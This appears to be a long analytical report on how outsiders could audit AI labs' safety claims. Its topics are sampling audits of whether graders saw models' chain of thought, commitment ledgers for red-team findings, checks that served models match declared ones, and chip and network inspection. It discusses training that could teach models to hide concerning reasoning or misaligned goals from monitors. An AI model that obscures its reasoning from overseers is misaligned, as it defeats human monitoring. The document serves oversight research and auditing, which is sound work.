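Mowshowitz quotes new estimates that Anthropic published in August for more models. They count the episodes with exposed reasoning that Anthropic actually trained on, which may be why the figure for Mythos Preview fell to 5.1%. The share was 2.7% for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 1.4% for Opus 4.7, 0.27% for Opus 4.8 and 0.2% for Opus 4.6. Mowshowitz describes all of these as lower bounds. Anthropic had thought it had removed almost every source of the problem, but it found more on further analysis. By August it also believed the exposure had made Mythos Preview's reasoning substantially harder to monitor.

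Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, reviewed the April disclosure in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. Redwood points out that the accident was at least the second of its kind. An earlier one had exposed the reasoning in less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples, near the end of training. Redwood estimates that noticing the larger error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 should have taken a few hours of work, and that setting up a process to catch such errors before training should have taken one person about two weeks. It also thanks Anthropic for reporting the problem openly.

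OpenAI disclosed a similar accident in May 2026. It had built a system to detect training on the chain of thought and used it to scan earlier training runs. According to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI concluded that this had probably done little harm, because seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the grader's scores and a measure of how well the model could be monitored stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on that measure, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

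Redwood mostly agreed, and wrote that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused. Part of the remaining concern is about rare statements. Suppose the model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader gave a lower score only to those. The model could have learned to stop mentioning it, and neither of OpenAI's measurements would have shown a change. Redwood estimated about a 3% chance that the training had suppressed concerning statements like this. It also found that the published evidence would not convince a reader who assumed OpenAI had reported selectively. A commitment made during training would be most useful to that reader.

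### An audit of what the graders saw

To make this premise auditable, the lab has to record each episode as it happens. The record includes the task, the model's reasoning and answer, the exact input each grader received, the scores, the training step, and whether the lab trained on the episode. During the run, the lab regularly publishes the root of a Merkle tree over the new records. A randomness beacon later determines which records the lab opens, and the auditor checks whether the graders' inputs contain the model's reasoning. A program can do most of this check, so the lab's need for secrecy will probably limit the sample size more than the auditor's time will.

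The detection formula for large sets gives the sample needed to find at least one exposed episode with 95% probability:

| Accident | Share of episodes exposed | Episodes to open |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April estimate | 8% | 36 |
| Mythos Preview, August estimate | 5.1% | 58 |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 2.7% | 110 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 199 |
| Opus 4.7 | 1.4% | 213 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.27% | 1,109 |
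| Opus 4.6, August estimate | 0.2% | 1,497 |
| Opus 4.6, earlier accident | 0.01% at most | at least 29,956 |

Redwood suggested checking 100 random samples of exactly what the graders received. That check would have had a 99.98% chance of finding the problem in Mythos Preview, where the fault rate was 8%. For Opus 4.6, the August estimate of the rate is 0.2%, which lowers the chance to 18%. Redwood wrote its review before that figure was available, and its estimate of a few hours of work now looks optimistic for that model, at least with simple random sampling.

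The audit depends entirely on the graders' inputs. If the lab commits only to transcripts and scores, the auditor sees the reasoning in every transcript, because the model wrote it there whether or not a grader read it. An exposed episode then looks exactly like any other, and opening all of them would reveal nothing. The lab's source code is a poor substitute, since it may show only what the programmers meant to send. The software should record the input at the last point before it reaches the grader. If it records the input any earlier, a later step could add the reasoning and the record would not show it. (The auditor also needs some assurance that the record is genuine, which is a separate problem.)

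Redwood proposes another test that the lab could run on many episodes, in which it changes only the reasoning and has the grader score the episode again. If the score changes by more than the grader's usual random variation, the reasoning is affecting it. This test could reveal an indirect leak, such as a grader receiving a summary of the reasoning that a simple text search would not recognize. But it could miss a grader that sees the reasoning and seldom reacts to it. In Redwood's view, OpenAI's comparison of graders could not rule out that access to the reasoning changed 1% of the scores. Rescoring makes sense as an additional check after the lab inspects the grader's inputs.

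The lab and the auditor must also agree beforehand on what the premise means. Before reinforcement learning, Anthropic trained Mythos Preview on transcripts from earlier models, and some of the filters that selected those transcripts had access to the reasoning. If "not graded during training" covers this selection, the lab has to commit to the filters' inputs too. Mythos Preview's answers, which graders are supposed to read, also occasionally contain text that resembles its private reasoning. The simplest rule is to count as reasoning only the text in the part of the transcript set aside for it.

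An audit like this can check other rules that a lab says it follows. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the chats went unfiltered from May 2025 to April 2026. Mowshowitz says this happened because they were flagged for internal use. If Anthropic had committed to a record of every conversation, including its flags and whether the filter ran, an auditor would have found the problem by sampling just one of these chats. The population has to include internal traffic, because an audit of only customers' conversations would have missed the problem.

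### A small fault late in training

The earlier accident with Opus 4.6 was too small for simple random sampling to find. Redwood thinks it may still have affected the model because it happened near the end of training. Redwood suggests auditing especially influential parts of training more closely, which stratified sampling can do.

Suppose a run has 10 million episodes, and graders saw the reasoning in 1,000 of them, all within the last 100,000. A simple random sample of 600 episodes has less than a 6% chance of including any of those 1,000. If the auditor instead draws 300 from the last 100,000 and 300 from the rest, the chance is 95%, because graders saw the reasoning in 1% of the late episodes. As with the biological weapons transcripts, this weakens the check on everything else.

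Dividing the sample by type of task could help even more. These faults came from software errors, and an error in the code for one group of tasks may well affect every episode in that group. If there are 400 groups and the auditor opens one episode from each, the audit is certain to find any error that affects every episode in a group, however small the group. If the error exposes the reasoning only half the time, opening five episodes from each group gives a 97% chance of finding it. That takes 2,000 episodes, not many more than simple sampling needed for Opus 4.6. The lab must commit to the groups and to each episode's place in training before the draw.

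### How much exposure is too much?

As with grading errors, a lab would do better to claim a low rate of exposure rather than zero. A Benzinga story posted on the trading platform Webull reports that Anthropic's new controls aim to keep the rate under 0.1%. To support that figure with 95% confidence, an auditor would need to open 2,995 random episodes and find no exposure in any of them.

It is not clear that 0.1% would be harmless. OpenAI ran experiments in which graders deliberately took the reasoning into account, and the features of the reasoning that it measured did not change substantially. All but one of these experiments affected more samples than the accidents had in any released model. Redwood found the results convincing for the features OpenAI had studied, but warned that others, such as rare mentions of a misaligned goal, might change after much less training. Training runs at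 leading labs are also so large that even a tiny share of one may involve more training than most published experiments have tested.

The consequences depend on how much of the safety case rests on the premise. Evidence that graders had damaged the chain of thought would weaken a core part of OpenAI's safety case. By Redwood's account, Anthropic did not rely much on the chain of thought. Anthropic later raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", but it attributed the change to incidents during cybersecurity tests. A lab could commit in advance to a rule, for example that if exposure exceeds 0.1%, it will stop counting a clean chain of thought as evidence until it has retested the model's reasoning.

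A model's reasoning could be misleading even if no grader saw it. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the CoT* reports that penalizing something in a model's answers also suppressed it in the chain of thought. The researchers' countermeasures made the reasoning easier to monitor in two of three settings, without making the models worse at their tasks. Pachocki and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can both give a model more control over what it writes in its reasoning. An audit of the graders' inputs would find nothing wrong in either case, so the lab also has to test how far the finished model's reasoning can be trusted.

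## How can a lab commit to red-team findings it cannot yet publish?

A lab usually keeps its training records private to protect its business or its users. The findings of a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses, can be dangerous to publish. If the team describes a flaw in a web browser before the browser's developers have fixed it, criminals can use the description. But while the lab keeps the flaw secret, outsiders have only the lab's word that it exists.

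Anthropic had this problem in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote that the model had found thousands of severe vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could exploit) in widely used software. Over 99% had no patch yet, so the researchers could describe only a few, and they acknowledged that this made some of their claims hard to verify. They published 15 hashes of reports and working exploits, and promised to release each document no later than 135 days after reporting the flaw. They also noted that a hash proves nothing about a file's contents and that the file could be empty.

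In May, Anthropic began a public ledger that applies the same idea to thousands of findings.

### What an entry shows

On November 2, 2026, the ledger held 7,349 commitments, each a SHA-3-512 hash. By then Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to the maintainers of 680 open-source projects. It knew of patches for 629 of them. The other 2,262 commitments are presumably for findings that Anthropic had not yet reported, had withdrawn, or had marked as duplicates.

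| Stage | What the public can see |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has not yet told the maintainer | The hash and a commitment date |
| Anthropic has sent its report | Also the status, the discovery date and severity ratings |
| The disclosure window has closed | Also the project, the type of bug, an identifier and the document behind the hash |
| Anthropic withdrew the entry before revealing the finding | The hash and the commitment date, struck through |
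| Anthropic withdrew the entry afterwards | Usually everything already revealed, with the date and reason |

The disclosure window is the time maintainers get to fix a flaw before Anthropic publishes it. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* currently sets this window at 90 days. For flaws reported from January 1, 2027, it will be 30 days for the two highest severity grades and 45 days for the rest. A patch closes the window early, though Anthropic generally waits some weeks longer before publishing full technical details. Anthropic can also extend the window.

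Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) gives three examples of reasons for withdrawing an entry: the finding was retracted, it duplicates a known issue, or its details were edited, which produces a new hash and a new entry. When Anthropic withdraws an entry before revealing it, the public cannot tell why.

The same page lists what goes into each hash, including the project, the location of the flaw, a description, the steps to reproduce it and a hash of the program that demonstrates it. The list does not include a salt. This is probably harmless for most entries, because nobody could guess a long technical description word for word. But Anthropic leaves unknown fields blank, which makes some entries easier for an outsider to guess. Adding a random salt would remove the doubt with almost no effort.

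The commitment date comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day Anthropic computed the hash or first listed it. In May, Anthropic described the ledger as a way to prove the commitment date, and its *Disclosure ledger* described publishing each hash immediately after an outside firm validated the finding. But Anthropic did not update the ledger from its launch on May 22 until late August, according to *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* by Garrity (2026), an analyst at the security company VulnCheck.

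An outsider can therefore rely only on the date when somebody independent saved a copy. Anthropic publishes a hash of each complete snapshot of the dashboard, which helps anyone who keeps the hash. For the launch figures, there is also an outside record. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a message sent to a public security mailing list the day after launch, records 1,596 reported vulnerabilities in 281 projects. With independent timestamps on every snapshot, like the ones in NoCherry, outsiders would not have to depend on someone happening to save a copy.

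### What the ledger leaves open

Once Anthropic opens an entry, anyone can check that the company had the finding by the time the hash appeared and has not altered it since. Unopened entries could still be mistaken or empty, and some findings could have no entry at all.

*Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (Garrity, 2026) identified one such gap in June. The ledger omitted the only flaw in the April announcement that had a number in the public CVE catalogue of vulnerabilities. Garrity could notice the omission only because the flaw was already public. It now appears on Anthropic's dashboard. Ten findings had also passed the 90-day deadline without being opened, though a published schedule makes missed deadlines easy to spot.

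By September the ledger had 247 entries marked as withdrawn or duplicate and only 202 marked as fixed. This led Garrity to question Anthropic's claim at the time that 91.4% of reviewed findings were real. The ledger counts don't contradict that claim, because Anthropic counts duplicates as real and may withdraw an entry just to correct it. But nobody outside Anthropic could tell how many of the withdrawals were false alarms. Garrity also mentions the maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, who received five findings from Mythos, one of which was a vulnerability.

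In November, Anthropic lowered three of its totals after discovering that many of its reported findings duplicated each other. The old hashes stayed in place, as the ledger's rules require.

### How many of the candidates are real?

By November, Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidates. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. If the same rate held for all the candidates, about 35,800 would be real.

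The estimate would be accurate to within a percentage point or two if the firms had reviewed a random sample of that size, but Anthropic gives priority to findings that look critical or high in severity. A candidate is any distinct crash or suspected flaw a model has produced, before any sorting. In April, Carlini and colleagues also had a second copy of the model check whether each report was "real and interesting" and filter out minor problems. The findings that reach the firms have therefore probably passed tests that many other candidates would fail.

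From the reviews alone, the overall rate of real candidates could be anywhere from 15.8% (6,009/37,966), if none of the 31,590 unreviewed candidates were real, to 99.0%, if all of them were. Neither extreme is plausible, but the size of the reviewed group doesn't narrow the range much, because the uncertainty is about the candidates nobody picked for review.

The kind of bug matters too. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on errors in how programs handle memory, partly because a standard tool detects these very reliably. All 112 such bugs that an earlier model reported in the Firefox browser were real. Errors in a program's logic have no equally simple test. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), an essay from the same month, argues that models do best on programs that resemble their training data, such as popular open-source projects, and worst on things like medical devices and industrial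 controls. A rate measured on popular open-source projects could therefore be far too high for those other systems.

A confirmed finding may also be less useful than it sounds. The 94.2% includes bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, for instance because they are in code that users can't normally reach.

### The 198 manual reviews

Soon after the April announcement, Tom's Hardware objected in *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* that the claim of "thousands" of severe flaws relied on just 198 manual reviews. In those reviews, contractors agreed with the model's severity rating 89% of the time and were within one level of it 98% of the time. Carlini and colleagues wrote that if these rates held for the remaining findings, they would have over a thousand more critical vulnerabilities and thousands more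 of high severity.

Anthropic had sent the contractors the findings it considered most severe, so the sample was not random. This was a bigger problem than the number of reviews. A random sample of 198 would give the agreement rate to within about 10 points, which is good enough for a claim about "thousands".

Much more data is available now. The November dashboard compares ratings for 1,868 findings, with exact agreement on 88.0% and agreement within one level on 97.9%. The early figures were clearly not a fluke. The average conceals a weakness in the top grade, however:

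| Model's rating | Findings | Firms gave the same rating |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 302 | 170 (56%) |
| High | 1,128 | 1,079 (96%) |
| Medium | 404 | 367 (91%) |
| Low | 34 | 27 (79%) |

The firms downgraded most of the other critical findings to high. If the same was true in April, the estimate of over a thousand critical vulnerabilities may have been almost double the correct number. The broader claim has held up better, since the firms rated 96% of the model's critical or high findings as either critical or high.

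Among the findings that both the model and a maintainer had rated by September, Garrity counted that the model rated 91.5% critical or high, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Anthropic explains that maintainers often apply project-specific rules that the model does not have. The more than 6,000 confirmed findings support the claim that Anthropic has found thousands of real vulnerabilities, but how many are severe depends on who rates them.

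### Adding a random challenge

The ledger has a schedule for opening entries, but nobody selects them at random. Anthropic decides which findings the firms review first, and patches and deadlines determine which ones the public sees.

An auditor sworn to secrecy could supply the missing challenge. Anthropic would commit to each candidate as soon as a model produced it, and a randomness beacon would later pick some for review, regardless of severity. The auditor would try to reproduce each selected flaw on an isolated computer and publish only the number that were real. By the formula used earlier for fresh test questions, a random sample of 738 candidates would be enough to estimate the share that are real to within 5 percentage points, and 185 would be enough to estimate it to within 10. The firms have already reviewed more than eight times as many candidates as the larger sample requires.

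This need not expose the flaws to many more people, because six outside firms already see unpatched ones. The bigger drawback is that it would use reviewers' time. Anthropic describes human review as the step that limits how fast it can report anything, and checking random minor bugs would leave less time for critical ones. A sample of 185 seems a reasonable compromise, as it would add about 3% to the reviews done so far.

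Withdrawn entries should be sampled separately. If a tenth of them were false alarms that Anthropic had quietly dropped, a random sample of 29 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. As in NoCherry, any document that Anthropic could not open would count as a failure.

The auditor also has to be free to publish an unwelcome result. Anthropic has already loosened its rules on sharing findings once. In May, Quartz (2026) reported that companies using Mythos to find flaws through Project Glasswing, a restricted program, could now share their findings with regulators, industry bodies and the public. Previously, the information had stayed inside the program.

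### Secrecy or proof?

A software bug can usually stay secret until there is a patch, but a weakness in the mathematics of encryption is harder to handle because many organizations may have to replace their systems before anyone can safely describe it.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and another on a weakened version of the AES cipher. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June and published in July. Neither attack affected any system in use, and Anthropic left open how researchers should handle an attack that did.

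On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said there was no immediate threat to the public, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. The statement names no algorithm and includes no commitment. Official warnings had been hard to interpret. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), the US National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, while a statement it issued with two other agencies the same day found no immediate and widespread threat. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings rattled markets.

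The labs could have published a salted hash of their findings without giving away the method. The hash would have let them prove later what they knew on December 5, and they would not have had to reveal when they discovered it. But it would not have helped outsiders decide that week how worried to be, because they needed evidence that the weaknesses were real and an idea of how serious they were.

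Google tried to provide such evidence in March 2026. As Bischoff recounts in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results*, the company said that a quantum computer could break a common form of encryption with far fewer resources than experts had thought. It kept the algorithm secret but published a zero-knowledge proof that it had one. Other researchers soon found that a flaw in the proof system let them prove false claims, including that the algorithm worked without a kind of operation it obviously needed. Google corrected the flaw in April. The algorithm stayed secret for only a few days.

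When an attack runs, a lab has a simpler way to show that it works without revealing how. The lab commits to its attack program, an auditor then chooses a secret key at random, and the lab tries to recover it. Anthropic ran a test of this kind on itself, choosing random keys for a weakened version of a cipher called LEA and checking that the model's attack recovered them.

*Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that anyone can check a complete attack by running the code, but a subtle speed-up may need a formal proof and human experts to check that the proof is about the right statement. The AES attack was a speed-up of this kind, faster only in theory. The model found it in a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct.

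### Flaws in the lab's own model

A red team may also find a prompt that gets past a lab's safeguards (a jailbreak), or discover that the model can help someone make a weapon. Anthropic already has private channels for reporting some of these findings. Its *Voluntary commitments* mentions rewards for finding weaknesses in the classifiers that block dangerous requests, and an email address for reporting jailbreaks. Its *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* proposes that developers disclose significant risks and remedies to each other. A ledger of such findings would give the public some evidence of what the lab knew, but it would have to work differently from the ledger for software.

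A lab is tempted to pad a list of flaws in other people's software, because a long list shows how capable its model is. With failures in its own safeguards, it is tempted to leave some out because they are embarrassing. Opening entries at random detects padding but not omissions. To guard against omissions, the lab should commit to every red-team session, including those that found nothing, so that an auditor could look for failures the lab never recorded as findings. Outside testers could publish a salted hash of their own report before sending it to the lab, which would make it hard for the lab to deny having received it.

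A patch date is also hard to define. Maintainers can often fix a memory error completely by changing a few lines of code, but a lab that blocks one jailbreak may find that a reworded version still works, or that the original works on a competitor's model. For software flaws that affect many projects, Anthropic's policy is to notify everyone concerned before publishing, which seems the right model here. The lab could commit in advance to a retest, for example one that counts a flaw as fixed only if new variations of the prompt fail at an agreed rate, and open the entry to the public once the other developers have had time to respond.

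Even unopened entries could help attackers. The software ledger covers hundreds of projects and conceals which one has an unpatched critical flaw, but if a ledger covered only one model, attackers would know that a new entry marked "critical" referred to that model. The lab could avoid this by publishing only the root of a Merkle tree at regular intervals, whether or not it had found anything, and showing the entries to an auditor.

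Some findings may never be safe to publish. If a model has given working instructions for a nerve agent, the transcript will be as dangerous in ten years as it is today. The lab can commit to the transcript and let a reviewer with the right expertise and security clearance read it under confidentiality, while the public sees only a severity grade. The commitment's date may be its most useful part, because it could show whether the lab knew about the danger before it released the model. That evidence would matter a great deal to a regulator after an accident, which is one reason a lab might not volunteer to keep a ledger of these commitments.

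## Do the committed records match what actually ran?

A committed set of red-team findings, transcripts, documents or training episodes contains only what the lab put into it, so sampling from it can't reveal what the lab left out, however many records the auditor opens. For financial audits, the PCAOB standard requires an auditor who suspects omissions to sample from a source that includes the omitted items. To find sales missing from a company's books, for instance, the auditor can start from the shipping documents.

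An AI auditor also needs something like shipping documents, meaning traces of the lab's work that exist whether or not the lab declares it. If the lab commits to one model and serves users another, the auditor can find the trace in the answers users receive. If the lab trains a model that it never declares, users see nothing, so the auditor has to look at the chips or the network cables.

### The model that users get

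A company can save money by answering some queries with a smaller model, or with the same model at lower numerical precision. Its safety test results may then not apply to what people are using. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit that can detect either change without revealing the model's weights.

1. The provider publishes a hash of the full-precision model that it claims to run.
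2. With every answer, it returns a commitment to the model's logits, the scores from which the model picked each token.
3. An auditor sends queries that look like any other user's. After receiving an answer, the auditor immediately reveals that the query was an audit and asks for a proof.
4. The provider runs the full-precision model over the same text and proves how far the committed scores were from the correct ones.

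The provider learns which queries are audits only after it has committed, so it has to treat every query as a possible audit.

The proof follows the tokens of the original answer because even an honest rerun might pick a different token at some point, and everything after it would change. At each step, the two sets of scores give two sets of probabilities, *p* and *q*, for the next token. One measure of the gap between them is the total variation distance,

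TV = ½ Σ |*pⱼ* − *qⱼ*|

which is 0 if they agree completely and 1 if they have nothing in common. The audit flags an answer if the distance is large at too many steps. Guo and colleagues tested this on Llama 3 70B, among other models, with questions from three datasets:

| What the provider ran | Steps with a distance above 0.1 | Answers flagged, depending on the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| The claimed model at the usual 16-bit precision | 0.017% | None |
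| The same model at 8-bit precision | 1.7% | 5% to 10% |
| The much smaller Llama 3 8B | 11% | 42% to 99% |

Suppose the provider uses the smaller model for a tenth of its queries and the audit flags 42% of those answers. Each audited query then has a 4.2% chance of being flagged, so auditing 70 queries gives a 95% chance of at least one flag. Lower precision is harder to detect. In the worst case, which involved another model, the audit flagged only 1.3% of the 8-bit answers, and the auditor would need 2,303 queries for the same 95% chance. Guo and colleagues suggest auditing about 3,000 queries a day, which is very few for a service that handles billions.

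Recording and hashing the scores slowed the models by 1% at most. Each proof took 400 to 900 times as long as the original answer, which is practical only because audits are so rare. The researchers ran the proofs in a secure enclave on an ordinary processor, so the auditor still has to trust the company that made the processor. A purely cryptographic proof would avoid this but require more computation. One way to reduce the computation is to sample within a single answer as well. In *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026), the provider commits to every stage of the computation and then proves only some of them. For a small model, proving 7 of 47 stages took 22% of the time needed to prove all of them, though a provider that tampered with only one stage would usually escape a single check.

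The false-alarm rate is the least certain number in IMMACULATE. Guo and colleagues estimate that the audit flags fewer than one honest answer in 100,000, but they tested only thousands of answers and extrapolated from those. They would allow up to three flags a day among 3,000 audited queries. If we cautiously assume that a cheating provider triggers a flag on 0.1% of audited queries, it exceeds the limit on about 35% of days and has roughly a two-in-a-million chance of staying within it every day for a month. Testing 3,000 honest answers without a flag would by itself show only that the false-alarm rate is probably below 0.1%, and at 0.1% an honest provider would exceed the limit as often as the cheating one.

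The analysis also assumes that the provider wants to save money and cheats on at least a tenth of its queries. If it cheats on one query in a hundred, the auditor needs about ten times as many queries. A lab might also give a few favored customers a version without safeguards, which would not save money. The auditor would never receive an answer from that version, and the customers who wanted it would be unlikely to ask for a proof.

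### When the weights are public

Auditors can check individual answers more directly if anyone can download the model. CommitLLM, which the Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems developed with the software company LambdaClass, is for companies that sell access to such open-weight models. The provider returns a short receipt with each answer and reveals the underlying record only if the customer challenges it. The receipt covers the settings as well as the weights, so the customer can also detect a change in how the provider selects tokens.

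Most of the work in a language model consists of multiplying large matrices of weights by lists of numbers. To check that a matrix *W* times a list *x* really gives *y*, the customer picks a secret random list *r* and computes *v* = *rW* once, in advance. If the provider's result is right, then

*v* · *x* = *r* · *y*

and checking this takes two short sums instead of the whole multiplication. A wrong *y* would almost certainly fail, because the provider has to commit to it without knowing *r*. According to LambdaClass' *CommitLLM*, the project's documentation, most other steps can also be checked exactly, but the attention step, in which the model relates tokens to each other, still needs a tolerance.

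In a routine audit, an ordinary processor takes 1.3 milliseconds to check one token from Llama 70B. The provider's overhead is higher than with IMMACULATE, since recording slows the model by 12% to 14%. LambdaClass separately measures the overhead of producing the commitments, which is larger. But a customer can catch a wrong model from a single opened answer, without collecting statistics over thousands. Customers can't use this check on the leading closed models, because they need the weights to prepare it.

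Recording may slow the model less when the provider processes many requests together. In *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026), the provider commits to a record of concepts that an interpretability tool detects inside the model. The paper reports a slowdown of 18.5% for one request at a time but at most 2.1% for 32 together, as a busy service would normally process them.

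### Inspecting random chips

None of these methods would reveal a model that the lab trained but never offered to the public. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, recommends that companies publish hashes of their training transcripts, but says this would not prove that they had disclosed every model. Shavit proposes inspecting the chips to find undisclosed models.

Software built into each AI chip would save a copy of the weights held in the chip's memory at random moments, about once every ten days, and log a hash of the copy. The owner would have to provide a training transcript that explains each hash. Inspectors would then examine randomly chosen chips, checking each one's serial number and log and looking for signs of tampering. If a chip had taken part in a secret training run, its log would probably contain a hash that no declared transcript could explain.

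To detect a run with probability *p*, the inspectors need to examine *s* chips in every period of *Tₘ* days, where

*s* ≥ [ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − (*H* / *aTC*)(1 − e^(−*fTₘ*)))] × *Tₘ* / *T*

Here *H* is the number of operations in the run, *a* is the number of operations a chip performs per day, *T* is the length of the run in days, *C* is the number of chips the company owns, and *f* is the number of copies each chip saves per day. The fraction *H*/*aTC* is the share of the company's chips that the run occupies. The bracket after it is the chance that a chip saves at least one copy during the period.

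In one of Shavit's examples, a company owns 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and secretly performs a run of 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations. Spread over a year, the run needs 314 chips. Each of them has a 95% chance of saving a copy in 30 days, so an inspection of a random chip exposes the run with probability 0.00314 × 0.95, or about 0.003. For a 90% chance of catching the run within 30 days of its end, the inspectors need

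ln 0.1 / ln(1 − 0.002983) = 771

inspections a year, or about 64 every 30 days. Strictly, this applies to runs of at least twice the size that the rules allow, because a copy saved before the run passed the limit would prove nothing.

That is a small number of inspections for such a large company, but some of the assumptions are out of date. If chips were three times as fast, the same run would need only 105 chips, and inspectors would have to examine 2,315 a year. With a million H100s instead of 100,000, they would have to examine about 7,700. Shavit expected this growth and suggested concentrating on the largest runs, which occupy more chips.

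The rise of reinforcement learning is a more serious problem for Shavit's plan, as it is for the protocol by Choi and colleagues, because both require companies to commit to their training data before each run. Shavit's plan also depends on chips that can log their activity reliably. By 2023, chipmakers had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features. Shavit hoped these older chips would gradually matter less, but a system needed soon must work with the chips already in data centers.

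One of the outdated assumptions was Shavit's view that nobody could repeat a training run exactly. This was too pessimistic, and there has been real progress since. Inspectors still need a complete registry of who owns which chips, because they cannot draw a random sample from chips they don't know about.

### Recording everything that crosses the network

Naci Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Cankaya's 2026 working draft, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes a system that could be added to existing data centers.

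1. Devices called network taps copy and hash everything that enters or leaves a group of AI servers. They are too simple to interpret any of it.
2. The verifier receives only the signed hashes. The lab sees the same signal and recomputes the hashes, so it can check that the taps leak nothing else.
3. The lab keeps the data and writes a manifest stating what each stretch of hashes represents, such as an answer to a customer.
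4. The verifier later picks some hashes at random, and the lab brings the data behind them into a sealed environment inside its own building, with no outside connection.
5. At least three separate computers there check the hashes, repeat the computation and compare their results. The lab trusts one of them, the verifier another and a third party the last. By default, only a minimal verdict leaves the environment.

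The taps commit the lab to all the traffic, so the lab no longer chooses what to commit to. It must be able to explain any part of that traffic later, and if it cannot produce the data for a chosen hash, it fails the challenge.

Cankaya's design is meant for an agreement between rival countries, so it avoids any digital chip that both sides would have to trust. The verifier might suspect the lab of using its chips to hide something, and the lab might suspect the verifier of using its own chips to steal the lab's weights. Both sides need to trust only simple parts that they can inspect, such as glass splitters that send the same light to two receivers.

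Even complete records of traffic don't capture all the computation. Shavit's secret run occupies 0.3% of the company's chips, and 1,000 random checks of the chips' working time would have a 96% chance of hitting it. But a training run might send very little over the outside cables compared with a chatbot that serves millions of people. If it produced only 0.001% of the traffic, 1,000 random checks of the traffic would have a 1% chance of hitting it.

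Cankaya therefore suggests also comparing the declared work with what the hardware could have done in the same time. Unexplained idle time on expensive chips would be suspicious. The verifier could also fill a server's free memory with random data and demand random pieces of it within a strict time limit. If the lab had used that memory for something else, it would have to fetch or recompute the pieces, and the verifier would notice the delay. As far as Cankaya knows, nobody has demonstrated that such a test can distinguish one server's memory from another's over a network.

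Training is harder to monitor than answering queries because the servers exchange far more data with each other. The taps would have to surround the whole training cluster or sample its much faster internal links. Nobody has built the full system, and Cankaya published the draft partly to find mistakes in it. The system also would not cover a data center the verifier doesn't know about, so it needs a chip registry as much as Shavit's plan does.

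### Can anyone repeat the work exactly?

The sealed computers have to repeat the lab's work and get the same result. The main objection to the design is that small differences in hardware and software may make this impossible.

The differences come from rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 1.004 to 1.00 twice and ends with 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. AI chips add many numbers in parallel, and the order can depend on the chip, the software and how many requests the chip handles at once (the batch size).

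*Signed but Steerable* (2026) measured the effect in models that turn text into lists of numbers for searching. Repeated runs were identical, but changing the batch size altered the numbers slightly, and even the smallest of these differences changes the hash. The differences were about 0.0000001 at 32-bit precision, about 0.0001 at 16-bit, and up to 0.03 with one form of 8-bit arithmetic.

An auditor can accept small differences, as in IMMACULATE and in repetitions of training segments. But a lab can then hide any cheating that stays within the tolerance. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, argues that auditors seldom need to accept this when a model is answering queries. In tests of several language models on Nvidia chips with unmodified standard software, the results were identical down to the last bit as long as these conditions stayed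 the same:

- the type of chip
- the exact weights
- the way the chips divided the work
- the software versions
- the batch size

Normally, only the batch size changes while the model is running, and the lab can record it as one extra number per step. The exceptions were certain models with compressed weights, for which the software added numbers in whatever order they arrived. Switching to different code fixed this for one of them.

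The auditor does not need the same chips. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates their rounding on an ordinary processor, and in one test it matched all 71 million intermediate values. Imitation is slow, but the auditor needs to repeat only a sample of requests. If 0.1% of a service's records are false, repeating 3,200 random requests gives a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. For a model that uses 100 billion weights per token, Cankaya estimates that this would take three server processors a day without imitating the rounding, and at least thirty processors with it.

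Exact repetition could also expose hidden work. If a lab secretly processes an extra request alongside the declared ones, the batch size changes, which may change the rounding. But some neighboring batch sizes gave identical results, and for prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, the batch size stopped affecting how the model processed the prompt.

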